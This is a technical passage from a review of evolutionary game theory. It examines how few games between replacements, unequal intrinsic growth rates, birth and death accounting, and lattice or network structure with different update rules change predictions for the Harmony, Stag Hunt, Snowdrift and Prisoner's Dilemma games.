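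The review's Stag Hunt, with payoffs of 1, 0.01, 0.8 and 0.2, has an ordinary threshold of 49%. Calculating the share at which a cooperator's reproduction and death are equally likely gives the threshold for a smaller number of games in a very large population:

| Games per replacement | Threshold share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | None (defectors win from any mixed start) |
| 3 | Above 99% |
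| 5 | 81% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 50% |
| Unlimited | 49% |

Playing few games between generations distorts this game up to larger values of s than it does Harmony, and Roca and colleagues also found that the ordinary outcome returns only near s = 100. One reason is that the two strategies earn almost the same near the ordinary threshold, so even a slight bias against cooperators moves the threshold a long way. A small population blurs the threshold but hardly changes its position.

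### Snowdrift: the mixture disappears

In the review's Snowdrift game, with payoffs of 1, 0.2, 1.8 and 0.01, the long-lived mixture with 19% cooperators is possible only if rare cooperators can spread. By the condition above, they spread only if s is more than about 5.

Roca and colleagues calculated how long a population of 100 spends at each number of cooperators before everyone uses the same strategy. With 100 games per replacement, the population stays near the usual mixture for a long time, whatever its starting point. With 10 games, the lasting mixture has fewer cooperators. With five games, no mixture lasts, and the population moves to full defection along a path that depends on where it started.

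Playing few games between generations can also change which strategy survives. In a Snowdrift game with payoffs of 1, 0.35, 1.65 and 0, Roca and colleagues found that defectors take over from almost any starting mixture if s is small. If s is large enough, cooperators almost always take over in the end, although the replicator equation predicts a mixture with only 35% cooperators. Defectors earn nothing from each other in this game, so the last few cooperators are very hard to eliminate.

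### Is the population simply too small?

At most 2s individuals collect a payoff between replacements, and nobody else can reproduce. Roca and colleagues point out that the results might therefore reflect a tiny effective population. To test this, they gave every individual a baseline fitness of s f/N per cycle in addition to its payoffs, so that those who had not played could also reproduce. At f = 1, the baseline and the game contribute about equally to the population's total fitness.

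In the Stag Hunt, a baseline of f = 0.1 barely changed the probability that cooperators take over. At f = 1 the threshold still shifted clearly, but less than before. At f = 10 or more, chance largely decided the outcome. Roca and colleagues concluded that a small effective population does not explain their results.

Adding the baseline to the one-game calculation supports them for the Stag Hunt but less so for Harmony. The expected change in the number of cooperators becomes x(1 − x) times

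2x/(2 + f) + 2[S − x(S + T)]/(S + T + f) − 2P(1 − x)/(2P + f)

Without a baseline, this is (S − T)/(S + T), as before. For a very large baseline f, it approaches (2/f)g(x), which has the same sign as the payoff advantage in the replicator equation. R and P matter again because, with a baseline, individuals who play also compete with those who don't.

In the Harmony example, cooperators increase until they make up 73% of the population even with one game per replacement (f = 1). Above f = 2, they have the advantage whatever their share of the population. In the Stag Hunt, full cooperation becomes stable only when f is about 4, and at f = 10 the threshold is still 66% instead of 49%.

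A large baseline amounts to weak selection, and other models give the same result in that limit. *Stochastic sampling of interaction partners versus deterministic payoff assignment* (Woelfing and Traulsen, 2009) shows analytically that a single interaction per individual is equivalent to playing the whole population when selection is weak, but not when it is strong. *Stochastic Payoff Evaluation Increases the Temperature of Selection* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2007) found that random variation in the number of games can itself weaken selection.

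### Playing against one's rival

In Fontanari's model of imitation, individuals also play a single game before comparing payoffs, yet the population follows the replicator equation. Playing few games is therefore not enough by itself to change the outcome.

Hauert and Miękisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, trace the difference to whether competitors also play each other. In their model each individual plays k partners, and the probability of switching is linear in the payoff difference. If the two individuals who compare payoffs have not played each other, k has no effect, because good and bad luck cancel out. If they have, each cooperator has directly helped its own rival. At k = 1 the replicator equation becomes

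dx/dt = x(1 − x)(S − T)

which is the one-game result of Roca and colleagues apart from the speed.

For larger k the effect shrinks but does not vanish. In the drivers' Snowdrift game with b = 3 and c = 2, the equilibrium share of cooperators falls from 50% to 17% if each driver has four partners, including the rival, and to zero if each has three. In a Stag Hunt where a share of the deer is worth four hares, having four partners raises the threshold from 25% to 33%. Defectors still win the Prisoner's Dilemma, but faster.

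The model with s games differs from Fontanari's in both respects. When s = 1, the rivals have always just played each other, and the chance of reproducing is a payoff divided by a total that also varies, so the effects of luck do not cancel out.

Playing few games between generations does not always harm cooperation, as Robson and Vega-Redondo's Stag Hunt with one game per round shows. The size of R matters a great deal there because the whole population compares the average payoffs of the two strategies.

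Roca and colleagues describe a similar reversal in the Ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of a sum of money and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. If everyone plays everyone between replacements, and offers and minimum acceptable shares evolve separately, both fall close to zero. If individuals play few games between replacements, and a copy of the richest replaces the poorest, the minimum acceptable share settles at around 40%. This is closer to what people do in experiments, but such an extreme replacement rule magnifies the effect of chance.

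### Judging a repeated game by one result

Partners who meet repeatedly can use strategies that respond to each other's behaviour, and luck then affects which of these strategies spread. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2023), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, studied a repeated donation game in which individuals imitate others based on their payoff in the last round. Cooperation still evolved, but at lower rates than when individuals compared average payoffs. With a benefit three times the cost, the average cooperation rate was 37% instead of 52%. With a benefit ten times the cost, it was 51% instead of 98%.

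A single round shows who earned more that time, but not how often they do. A defector earns b if its partner forgave it in the last round and nothing if the partner retaliated, while cooperators steadily earn b − c. If selection is strong, cooperators resist defectors only if they retaliate more than half the time, however large the benefit. Remembering two or three recent payoffs was enough to bring cooperation close to the usual level.

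*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) lets each individual choose just one partner before strategies change, and reports that adding more partners makes no difference. In populations of 1,000 with a mutation rate of 1%, strategies that remember the last two rounds reached the maximum payoff in all four games. But each game lasts for infinitely many rounds, so the payoff from a single partner is already a long-run average, and chance affects payoffs mainly through the choice of partner.

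### Where replacement could be this fast

Roca and colleagues mention strong predation and captive breeding as conditions under which a new trait can spread within a few generations. These cases support a small s less than they seem to, because strong selection can spread a trait quickly even when each individual has hundreds of encounters in its lifetime. A small s requires that only the last few encounters in the whole population determine who reproduces next.

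Social learning fits this description better. People can change their behaviour after one encounter, or copy someone after seeing their latest result, long before either person's results have averaged out. Roca and colleagues say their model applies mainly to social and cultural evolution, although they describe the model in terms of births and deaths.

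## When strategies grow at different rates apart from the game

The replicator equation treats a strategy's payoff as its whole growth rate, so it can predict the wrong outcome if cooperators and defectors would reproduce at different rates without playing the game. This can happen even in a very large population whose members play many games. In *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory*, Corina Tarnita and Arne Traulsen argue that living things often differ in this way, so the field's default expectations, such as that defectors win every Prisoner's Dilemma, can be wrong.

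### Counting individuals instead of shares

Tarnita and Traulsen start from the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use for species that compete with, eat or help each other. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra published them separately, in 1925 and 1926. As *A replicator model with transport dynamics on networks for species evolution* points out, they describe population sizes, while the replicator equation describes shares. For n_C cooperators and n_D defectors they are

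dn_C/dt = n_C(r_C + R n_C + S n_D)

dn_D/dt = n_D(r_D + T n_C + P n_D)

The intrinsic growth rates r_C and r_D are how fast each type multiplies when individuals are too rare to affect one another. R, S, T and P keep their places in the payoff table, but each is now the effect of one individual on another's growth rate. These effects can be negative, since each extra neighbour in a crowded place leaves less food. Both populations stay finite if R and P are negative and ST is less than RP.

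With n for the total population, the effects on a cooperator add up to n f_C and those on a defector to n f_D. The share of cooperators therefore changes at the rate

dx/dt = n x(1 − x)[(r_C − r_D)/n + f_C − f_D]

The factor n in front affects only the speed of change. Without it, the equation is the replicator equation with one extra term, the difference in growth rates divided by the total population. This term is zero if both types have the same growth rate, and it approaches zero if the population grows without limit. In every other case the change in the share x depends on n, which is also changing, so no equation for x alone can describe the population.

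### A Prisoner's Dilemma with a stable mixture

Tarnita and Traulsen's example has R = −3, S = −5, T = 1 and P = −4, which is the payoff order of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperators help defectors and defectors harm cooperators, so an ecologist would class the pair as predator and prey, or parasite and host.

Suppose first that both intrinsic growth rates are 1. Defectors alone multiply until their growth rate, 1 − 4n_D, falls to zero at n_D = 0.25 (in units of a million individuals, for example). A few cooperators added to that population have a growth rate of 1 − 5 × 0.25 = −0.25, so they die out, as the replicator equation predicts.

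Now raise the cooperators' growth rate to 1.5. The same calculation gives +0.25, and cooperators spread when they are rare. Cooperators on their own would reach 0.5, and a few defectors among them would grow at 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so defectors spread when rare too. The population settles where neither type grows:

3n_C + 5n_D = 1.5

4n_D − n_C = 1

The solution is n_C = 1/17 and n_D = 4.5/17, so cooperators are 2/11 of the population, or about 18%. At this share a cooperator's payoff is 1.55 lower than a defector's. This gap equals the extra term, which is 0.5 divided by the total n_C + n_D = 0.324. With equal growth rates, the right-hand side of the first equation is 1 and the solution has n_C = −1/17, so no mixture exists.

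The table shows the outcome of the same game for other growth rates.

| r_C | r_D | Cooperators | Defectors | Share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 18% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 37.5% |
| 1 | −1 | 0.33 | 0 | 100% |
| −0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Both die out |

If both growth rates are positive, cooperators survive when r_C/r_D exceeds S/P, which is 1.25 here. They never take over completely in that case, because defectors gain from their presence. With r_D = 1, the cooperators' share stays below 80% however fast they grow. In the fourth row, defectors can't live without cooperators and gain too little from them to survive.

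In other games where defectors would otherwise win, a faster growth rate can let cooperators win or make the outcome depend on the starting conditions, as in a Stag Hunt. Tarnita and Traulsen conclude that the usual division into four games is not very informative when growth rates differ. Some dilemma remains in a population like the one in the second row, although they say there is none. Cooperators survive, but the mixture holds 0.32 million individuals, where cooperators alone would number 0.5 million. Defectors therefore reduce the population by about a third, much as they lower the average payoff in Snowdrift.

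### Why a large population doesn't help

Tarnita and Traulsen argue in a footnote that the extra term can matter even in a population as large as a flask of bacteria, where its denominator n makes it small. Near a share where the two strategies earn the same, the payoff difference is also close to zero, so a small extra term can move the equilibrium or change its stability.

In the example, dividing R, S, T and P by a million makes each individual affect the others a million times less. The population then settles at about 59,000 cooperating individuals and 265,000 defecting ones, so cooperators still make up 18%. The extra term is a million times smaller, but so is the payoff difference it has to balance. A bounded population of any size stops growing only when the combined effect of all neighbours is as large as the intrinsic growth rate.

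Normalising to R = 1 and P = 0 can now change the population's behaviour too. Subtracting P from all four numbers and dividing by R − P turns the example into R = 1, S = −1, T = 5 and P = 0, and a population with those effects would grow without limit.

### Moving the growth difference into the game

The problem is milder if crowding doesn't change how strongly individuals affect each other, for instance because everyone plays a fixed number of games. The growth rates are then r_C + f_C and r_D + f_D, and

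dx/dt = x(1 − x)[r_C − r_D + f_C − f_D]

If cooperators grow faster than defectors by a constant δ apart from the game, measured in the same units as R = 1 and P = 0, the population follows the replicator equation for a game with S + δ in place of S and T − δ in place of T. The sum S + T stays constant. A Prisoner's Dilemma with S + T above 1 becomes Snowdrift once δ exceeds −S, and one with S + T below 1 becomes a Stag Hunt once δ exceeds T − 1. The donation game with S = −0.5 and T = 1.5 has S + T = 1, so it changes directly into Harmony once δ exceeds 0.5.

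Tarnita and Traulsen regard this case as no different in substance, since the original payoffs still give the wrong prediction. But here the replicator equation remains valid, and only the payoff table needs correcting. The correction can also hurt cooperators: if they spend resources on helping even when nobody is near, their intrinsic growth rate is lower, and the resulting negative δ can turn Snowdrift into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

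When crowding matters, a replicator equation can still describe the population if the game has an extra strategy. Hofbauer and Sigmund showed that the replicator equation for a game with m strategies is equivalent to a Lotka-Volterra system of m − 1 species, whose growth rates may differ. A game with two strategies corresponds to a single species, whose size is the ratio of cooperators to defectors. In Snowdrift, this ratio approaches S/(T − 1), as a species approaches its carrying capacity.

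*Spatial Evolutionary Games with small selection coefficients* (2014) shows how to convert one system into the other. In the example with growth rates of 1.5 and 1, the method adds a third strategy that always earns 0. Against this strategy, a cooperator earns 1.5 and a defector earns 1. The equilibrium has 4% cooperators, 20% defectors and 76% of the third strategy, so cooperators are again 18% of cooperators and defectors combined. The third strategy behaves like empty space, which is why a Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology press release, *New Study Calls for a Rethink of Cooperation in Biology* (2025), calls such an addition artificial.

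Çelik, Isoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games*, also use the equivalence for games with more than two players. According to *Higher-order equivalence of Lotka-Volterra and replicator dynamics*, however, one can't simply treat the species in one system as the strategies in the other.

### Yeast, and when not to say "cooperation"

Tarnita and Traulsen's main example is yeast that makes invertase, an enzyme that splits sugar. Gore and colleagues found that producers and non-producers of the enzyme coexist stably. Biologists had expected non-producers to take over, because they considered the enzyme a public good and its producers cooperators. In Tarnita and Traulsen's view, coexistence is puzzling only to someone who starts from the replicator equation. In a medium with only table sugar, a rare producer keeps 1% of its glucose, which gives it a substantial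 growth advantage over a non-producer. The Lotka-Volterra equations would have allowed for either coexistence or a takeover by non-producers, depending on the size of that advantage.

Gore and colleagues count the 1% of the sugar that producers keep as part of a payoff that rises steeply when sugar is scarce, while Tarnita and Traulsen count it as intrinsic growth. Both are valid, but the Lotka-Volterra version assumes that each additional neighbour has the same effect, which doesn't fit a nutrient with strongly diminishing returns. Tarnita and Traulsen concede that their equations would have given only a wider range of outcomes that includes the correct one, and they recommend models that track the sugar itself. They see the same problem in bacteria that release molecules to collect iron, since the producers again keep part of the benefit.

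They therefore argue that if two types grow at different rates apart from their interaction, researchers should not call the interaction a Prisoner's Dilemma or the types cooperators and defectors, because those terms imply a prediction that doesn't apply. They also want the field to reconsider "altruism", "public good", "cheater" and "free-rider", and they object to treating mutualism between species as the counterpart of cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a bounded system with equal growth rates, two species that help each other always coexist, so the proper counterpart is a game like Snowdrift.

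The case against using the term "Prisoner's Dilemma" is stronger than the case against "cooperation", because "Prisoner's Dilemma" names a game with a known outcome under the replicator equation. "Cooperation" also describes what an individual does for others, and a yeast cell that feeds its neighbours does so whether or not its lineage survives.

### The case for the baseline

The replicator equation is exact when strategies have equal intrinsic growth rates, and many models set these rates equal on purpose. *Diffusion-induced instabilities promote cooperation in eco-evolutionary networks* (2026), for example, gives cooperators and defectors the same baseline birth and death rates. Within a single well-mixed population, only the payoff difference then determines which strategy increases in frequency. Equal rates are needed to isolate the effect of the game, because unequal rates would also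 change the strategies' frequencies.

The equation also holds approximately in some models that don't assume it. Gerlee (2022), in *Weak Selection and the Separation of Eco-evo Time Scales using Perturbation Analysis*, shows that in a wide class of population models under weak frequency-dependent selection, the population size settles first, while the shares hardly change, and then the shares follow a generalised replicator equation. The shares can stay nearly constant while the population size settles only if the two types grow at nearly the same rate, so this result applies to small growth differences but not to one of 50%.

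The assumption that strategies grow equally apart from the game is easiest to defend for imitation among people. Under the proportional imitation rule nobody is born or dies, so there is no intrinsic growth rate to differ. Tarnita and Traulsen exempt the study of human social behaviour from their criticism. People may still copy a behaviour for reasons other than its payoff, such as habit or admiration. If one strategy has such an appeal, the effect resembles the constant δ above.

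### Births and deaths in place of payoffs

Krzysztof Argasinski and Mark Broom raise a more basic objection, that a payoff in units of "fitness" is hard to measure. A biologist would struggle to count offspring that were never born because of a cost. In *Ecological theatre and the evolutionary game* (2012), they replace each payoff with two numbers, the probability of dying in an encounter and the number of offspring that result from it.

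In their version of the Hawk-Dove game, the winner of a contest has W offspring and two Hawks who fight each die with probability d before they can reproduce. A Hawk that meets another Hawk can expect (1 − d)W/2 offspring, and it loses its own life with probability d. Its payoff is therefore

(1 − d)W/2 − d = [W − d(W + 2)]/2

This is the standard Hawk-Dove payoff with a prize of W and a loss of d(W + 2). The loss depends on the prize because a dead Hawk also loses the offspring it would have had. If winners have two offspring, Hawks and Doves coexist only if more than half of the Hawks in fights between Hawks die. An observer can check this by counting deaths.

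The match with the standard game holds only if the population can grow without limit and nothing else kills or feeds the animals. Argasinski and Broom add a fixed number of nest sites, so that a newborn survives only if it finds a free one. One simulation has 10,000 sites, W = 5 and d = 0.8, and 1% of survivors die from other causes in each round. While nearly all sites are free, selection pushes Hawks towards about 90% of the population. As the sites fill, Hawks decline, and the population settles at 9,959 individuals, 1.3% of them Hawks.

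Neither Hawks nor Doves have an advantage apart from the game here, and the shortage of nests affects their newborns equally. The shortage still doesn't cancel from the replicator equation, because it lowers the value of winning without changing the danger of fighting. Equal treatment outside the game is therefore not quite enough to justify the baseline. *Instant cost and delayed reward* (Argasinski, Rudnicki and Szczelina, 2026) explains that crowding cancels if it kills adults of both types at the same rate, but not if it kills juveniles.

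*Interaction rates, vital rates, background fitness and replicator dynamics* (Argasinski and Broom, 2017) adds the frequency of encounters to the model. A strategy's growth rate from the game is the average outcome of an encounter multiplied by the number of encounters per unit of time, so a strategy that gains less each time can still spread if it interacts more often. Births and deaths from an animal's other activities enter the model separately. On this view, selection is weak when the game is rare in an animal's life, so the assumption of weak selection is doubtful for frequent conflicts over food or mates.

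### What to measure

In a laboratory population, the first test is to grow each type alone from a low density under the same conditions. If the two growth rates agree within measurement error, the extra term in the Lotka-Volterra version is zero.

If the rates differ, the experimenter also needs to know how the types affect each other. To find out, the experimenter can grow each type alone to its ceiling and then add a few individuals of the other type. In the worked example, cooperators start at a growth rate of 1.5 and stop growing at 0.5 million, while defectors start at 1 and stop at 0.25 million. Rare cooperators then grow at 0.25 among defectors, and rare defectors at 1.5 among cooperators. These six numbers are enough to calculate all four effects. For example, S is the change in the cooperators' growth rate, from 1.5 to 0.25, divided by the 0.25 million defectors, which gives −5.

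If the effects are linear, the growth rates of the two types when rare show which types survive. The replicator equation would have predicted the survivors from the four effects alone. If both give the same answer, the baseline is right about the survivors even though the growth rates differ. In the example they disagree, because the effects alone form a Prisoner's Dilemma but each type can invade the other. Mixed cultures at several intermediate shares would show whether the effects are linear, which they are not in yeast.

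Measuring each type only on its own is risky. *The balance between intrinsic and ecological fitness reveals hidden regimes* (2025) separates intrinsic growth from interaction within the replicator equation and finds that interactions can hide a genetic difference in fitness or make one appear where none exists. Turner and Chao avoided this problem by competing two types of virus in shared cells, at a fixed number of viruses per cell. The fitness they measured already included any difference in growth apart from the game, so their measurements could serve as payoffs in the replicator equation without correction.

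## Lattices and networks measured against the well-mixed reference

On a lattice, individuals sit on a regular grid and play only their nearest neighbours. In 1992 Nowak and May put a Prisoner's Dilemma on a square lattice, and cooperators survived where the replicator equation for well-mixed populations predicts none. In 2004 Hauert and Doebeli put Snowdrift on a similar lattice and often found fewer cooperators than the equation predicts. The two studies also used different rules for changing strategy.

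### How a cluster of cooperators grows

Nowak and May used unconditional imitation, the rule of copying the most successful neighbour. Their games lie close to the edge S = 0, with T between 1 and 2, where defectors take over a well-mixed population.

On a square lattice where each player has eight neighbours, with S = 0 and T = 1.5, a straight front between cooperators and defectors advances into the defectors' region by one row per step. A cooperator in the front row has five cooperating neighbours, two beside it and three behind it, and earns 5. The defector facing it has only three cooperating neighbours and earns 4.5, so all defectors along the front copy the cooperators.

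For other payoffs, the front advances if 5 + 3S is more than 3T, or

T − S < 5/3

On a triangular lattice, where each site has six neighbours, the limit is 2. The table shows how much of each unit square meets these conditions, next to the well-mixed cooperation index for an initial cooperator fraction of one half.

| Game | Well-mixed index | Front advances, 8 neighbours | Front advances, 6 neighbours |
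|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.5 | 94% | 100% |
| Snowdrift | 0.5 | 94% | 100% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 22% | 50% |

These percentages fit the simulations by Roca and colleagues, in which unconditional imitation on these two lattices produced almost full cooperation in the Stag Hunt and clearly more cooperation than the well-mixed reference in Snowdrift and the Prisoner's Dilemma. They are not themselves simulated levels of cooperation, since real fronts have corners and collide.

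A lone cooperator has no such advantage, because at S = 0 it earns nothing and copies a defector in the next step. Hauert proposed as a rule of thumb that cooperation emerges if a 3 × 3 block of cooperators can grow. Roca and colleagues confirmed this for unconditional imitation with eight neighbours and found that a 2 × 3 block is enough. If one third of 10,000 individuals cooperate at random, about 27 blocks of 2 × 3 cooperators exist at the start. This is why the final state under unconditional imitation hardly depends on the starting share of cooperators, even in the Stag Hunt.

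Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance objected in 1993 that the cooperation in Nowak and May's games depended on everyone changing strategy at the same moment. In one of those games, it disappeared when individuals changed one at a time. Roca and colleagues tested the effect of timing across the whole S-T plane. Timing made almost no difference with proportional imitation, and with unconditional imitation it mattered mainly in the corner of the Snowdrift square where S is below about 0.3 and T is above about 1.67. Huberman and Glance's game lies in that corner.

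### Three lattice studies of Snowdrift

Most studies of Snowdrift on lattices use games on the diagonal S + T = 2, where the well-mixed share of cooperators equals S. Three of them reached three different conclusions:

| Study | Rule for changing strategy | Cooperation compared with the well-mixed share |
|---|---|---|
| Killingback and Doebeli (1996) | Unconditional imitation | Higher |
| Hauert and Doebeli (2004) | Proportional imitation | Slightly higher at low T, lower at medium and high T |
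| Sysi-Aho and colleagues (2005) | Best response | Lower at low T, higher at high T |

Hauert and Doebeli explained their result by arguing that Snowdrift payoffs keep clusters of cooperators from forming and growing. Roca and colleagues doubted this because Nowak and May's games lie almost on the border between Snowdrift and the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Snowdrift payoffs broke up clusters and Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs did not, something should change abruptly at that border, but the payoffs and equilibria change smoothly there, as do the simulated outcomes under one rule.

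Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, repeated the 2004 and 2005 studies with the same lattice and starting conditions, changing only the rule, and reproduced both results exactly. Under best response, cooperation rose and fell in steps, staying constant over a range of games and then jumping, but its average over the Snowdrift square equalled the well-mixed average. The steps arise because an individual with eight neighbours should cooperate if fewer than 8x_e of them do. The number of cooperating neighbours is a whole number, so all games with 8x_e between 3 and 4, for example, lead to the same choices.

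The well-mixed reference also depends on the update rule. On a complete network, unconditional imitation drives Snowdrift to full cooperation or full defection instead of x_e. Comparing a lattice under unconditional imitation with x_e therefore changes both the links and the rule. The table gives the effect of an eight-neighbour lattice under each rule, from an initial cooperator fraction of one half.

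| Rule | Stag Hunt | Snowdrift | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | Much more cooperation | Less | Almost no change |
| Multiple replicator | Much more | Less | Almost no change |
| Moran-like | Slightly more | Little change | Almost no change |
| Unconditional imitation | Almost full cooperation | More | More |
| Best response | No change | Same average, in steps | No change |

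The Harmony game ends in full or nearly full cooperation under every update rule. Lattices raise cooperation under all the imitation rules only in the Stag Hunt, but most earlier work studied the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the benefit comes almost entirely from unconditional imitation.

Whether a lattice promotes cooperation also depends on the game. Roca and colleagues point out that a researcher who used Hauert and Doebeli's rule but studied the Stag Hunt would have concluded that lattices strongly favour cooperation.

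### Local and global shares

In a well-mixed population, everyone faces the global share of cooperators, x, while on a lattice each individual faces the local share among its own neighbours. Roca and colleagues attribute the effects of structure to the difference between the local and global shares.

If clusters on a lattice raise the local share of cooperators above the global share, the outcome can differ from the well-mixed reference in games with a mixed equilibrium x_e. In a Stag Hunt, cooperation wins on the lattice and loses in the well-mixed population when x_e lies between the two shares. In Snowdrift, the population stops changing when the local share reaches x_e. The global share is then still below x_e, so there are fewer cooperators than in the reference. Harmony and the Prisoner's Dilemma have no mixed equilibrium, so their outcomes don't change.

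Not everyone can have a larger share of cooperators among their neighbours than there is in the whole population. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, the average local share always equals the global share, because each cooperator counts as a neighbour equally often. Clustering can only give some individuals more cooperating neighbours and others fewer. The argument that a higher local share helps cooperation still works if that share is measured only among individuals with neighbours of both types, since only they can change by imitation. Defectors surrounded by defectors lower the global share but have no cooperators to imitate.

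In one of Roca and colleagues' examples, a Stag Hunt with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, the threshold x_e is 65%. A well-mixed population that starts half cooperative ends in full defection, but on the eight-neighbour lattice cooperators take over. At the start, about one individual in seven has, by chance, at least six cooperators among its eight neighbours, a share above the threshold. Cooperators with few cooperating neighbours soon disappear, and the remaining cooperators convert the defectors around them.

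Local shares also differ between the two types. At a straight front in this game, a cooperator has a local share of 5/8, which is below the threshold, but it earns more than the defector opposite (3.05 versus 1.95) because that defector's local share is only 3/8.

This difference also helps cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma under unconditional imitation, but not under proportional imitation, which makes the front ragged. With S = −0.2 and T = 1.2, front cooperators earn 4.4 and front defectors 3.6, so cooperators gain ground at first under both rules. All front defectors switch in the same step under unconditional imitation, which keeps the front straight, while only about 3% of them do under proportional imitation.

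Suppose only one of these defectors switches to cooperation. It now has three cooperating and five defecting neighbours and earns 2. The defectors beside it have gained a cooperating neighbour and earn 4.8 each, more than the 4.4 that some front-row cooperators earn, so those cooperators may switch to defection. The effect is stronger in Snowdrift. With S = 0.3 and T = 1.7, a defector beside the lone cooperator earns 6.8, more than any cooperator it touches. In the Stag Hunt example, the same defector earns only 2.6 while the front row still earns at least 3.05, so cooperation continues to spread.

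### A random network as a second reference

A lattice differs from a well-mixed population in two ways. Each individual has only a few partners, who stay the same from step to step, and these partners are close together in space. To separate the effects of these differences, Roca and colleagues added a network in which everyone has as many neighbours as on the lattice, but with links drawn at random. If the lattice and this network give the same results, the spatial arrangement has no effect of its own.

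The lattice and the random network give similar results when every player has four neighbours. With proportional imitation, both raise cooperation in the Stag Hunt and lower it in Snowdrift by similar amounts relative to the well-mixed reference. As the number of neighbours increases to six or eight, the random network moves closer to that reference, while the lattice moves further from it, especially in the Stag Hunt.

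The difference comes from clustering, the probability that two neighbours of the same individual are also neighbours of each other. Clustering is zero on the square lattice with four neighbours. With eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones, 12 of the 28 pairs of neighbours are adjacent, so clustering is 3/7. On the triangular lattice it is 2/5.

Clustering lets a successful group of cooperators spread. When a defector copies a cooperator, it is also linked to some of that cooperator's neighbours, who are probably cooperators too. The new cooperator therefore starts with a high share of cooperating neighbours and can resist the defectors around it. On a random network, its only link to the group is the cooperator it copied.

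The number of neighbours explains an older disagreement about why networks support cooperation. Michael Cohen, Rick Riolo and Robert Axelrod found in 2001 that random networks support cooperation as well as lattices do, and concluded that cooperation depends on keeping the same partners. Later studies credited clustering instead. Cohen and colleagues had used lattices with four neighbours, which have no clustering, while the later studies had used eight.

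Roca and colleagues also rewired 1% of the links of their lattices at random, which considerably shortens the paths between distant individuals but leaves most of the clustering intact. Cooperation spread faster than on the original lattices, but the final shares of cooperators were almost identical.

### Stopping too early

Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, compared lattices with well-mixed populations across the whole range of games and concluded that space often promotes cooperation, including in a small but important range of Prisoner's Dilemmas. He also found that the rule for changing strategy had almost no effect on the results. Roca and colleagues reject both the general claim about the Prisoner's Dilemma and the claim about rules, partly because Hauert's simulations ran for only 48 steps.

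Lattices need more time than well-mixed populations because strategies change only where cooperators and defectors meet. In the Stag Hunt with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, a defector on a straight front picks a cooperator for comparison with probability 3/8 and then copies it with probability 1.1/13.2 = 1/12, so about one front defector in 32 switches per step. At that rate a front moves one or two rows in 48 steps, while Hauert's lattice had 51 rows. A snapshot after 48 steps would show a mixture of clusters, even though the game ends in full cooperation.

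Hauert stopped the simulations early to keep the edges of a small lattice from influencing the result. Roca and colleagues reply that a cluster has to grow across the whole lattice before the population settles, so the edges will affect any run long enough to reach that point. Measuring the effect of size requires simulating a larger lattice.

### Weak selection: a network as a different game

According to Hauert, a mutant with a fixed fitness that does not depend on its neighbours has the same probability of taking over under the Moran process on a lattice as in a well-mixed population. The lattice only slows the takeover. The probability is also the same on every network in which the total strength of the links leading into each position equals the total leading out. Structure therefore affects the games by changing who plays whom.

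Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, calculated this effect for weak selection. They considered an infinitely large network in which everyone has k neighbours, with k at least 3. The population then follows the replicator equation for a game with altered payoffs:

S′ = S + Δ and T′ = T − Δ

while R and P stay the same. The network thus adds the constant Δ to the payoff advantage g(x) at every share of cooperators, as a faster growth rate for cooperators would. With R = 1 and P = 0, the constant is:

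| Rule | What happens in each step | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Birth-death | An individual reproduces in proportion to fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour | (1 + S − T)/(k − 2) |
| Death-birth | A random individual dies, and its neighbours compete for the place in proportion to fitness | (k + 1 + S − T)/[(k + 1)(k − 2)] |
| Imitation | A random individual keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, in proportion to fitness | (k + 3 + 3S − 3T)/[(k + 3)(k − 2)] |

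(The 2008 preprint of Roca and colleagues' paper on spatial structure gives the death-birth formula under the name of imitation and the reverse. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, a later paper, uses the death-birth formula as Ohtsuki and Nowak published it.)

The derivation rests on a difference in speed. When selection is weak, strategies spread between neighbours almost regardless of payoff, so the arrangement of the two types settles long before their shares change. A cooperator then has, on average, the local share

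[(k − 2)x + 1]/(k − 1)

and a defector has (k − 2)x/(k − 1). With three neighbours and half the population cooperating, these are 75% and 25%. Putting them into the payoffs gives the average change in x.

One of Ohtsuki and Nowak's examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 5, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 1, which normalises to S = −0.25 and T = 1.75. In a well-mixed population, defectors take over. With three neighbours and the death-birth rule, Δ is (4 − 0.25 − 1.75)/4 = 0.5. The altered game has S′ = S + Δ = 0.25 and T′ = T − Δ = 1.25, which makes it a Snowdrift game with a stable mixture of 50% cooperators. With four neighbours, Δ falls to 0.3 and the mixture has only 10% cooperators. With five or more neighbours, S′ is negative and defectors take over again.

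The other two rules leave this game a Prisoner's Dilemma for any number of neighbours. Under the birth-death rule Δ is negative, so the network increases the defectors' advantage. Cooperators have more cooperating neighbours than defectors do, but they also help the neighbours they compete with for places, and under this rule that help at least offsets the benefit of having more cooperating neighbours.

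In the donation game on a network where each player has k neighbours, the death-birth rule favours cooperators if the benefit is more than k times the cost, and the imitation rule favours them if it is more than k + 2 times the cost. The birth-death rule never favours them. With a benefit of 4, a cost of 1 and three neighbours, the death-birth rule turns the donation game into the Harmony game with S = 0.25 and T = 0.75.

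In Snowdrift too, changing the update rule can reverse a network's effect on cooperation. The death-birth and imitation rules always raise cooperation above the well-mixed share. The birth-death rule raises it only if x_e is above one half and lowers it otherwise. Ohtsuki and Nowak note that this agrees qualitatively with Hauert and Doebeli, although those simulations did not use weak selection.

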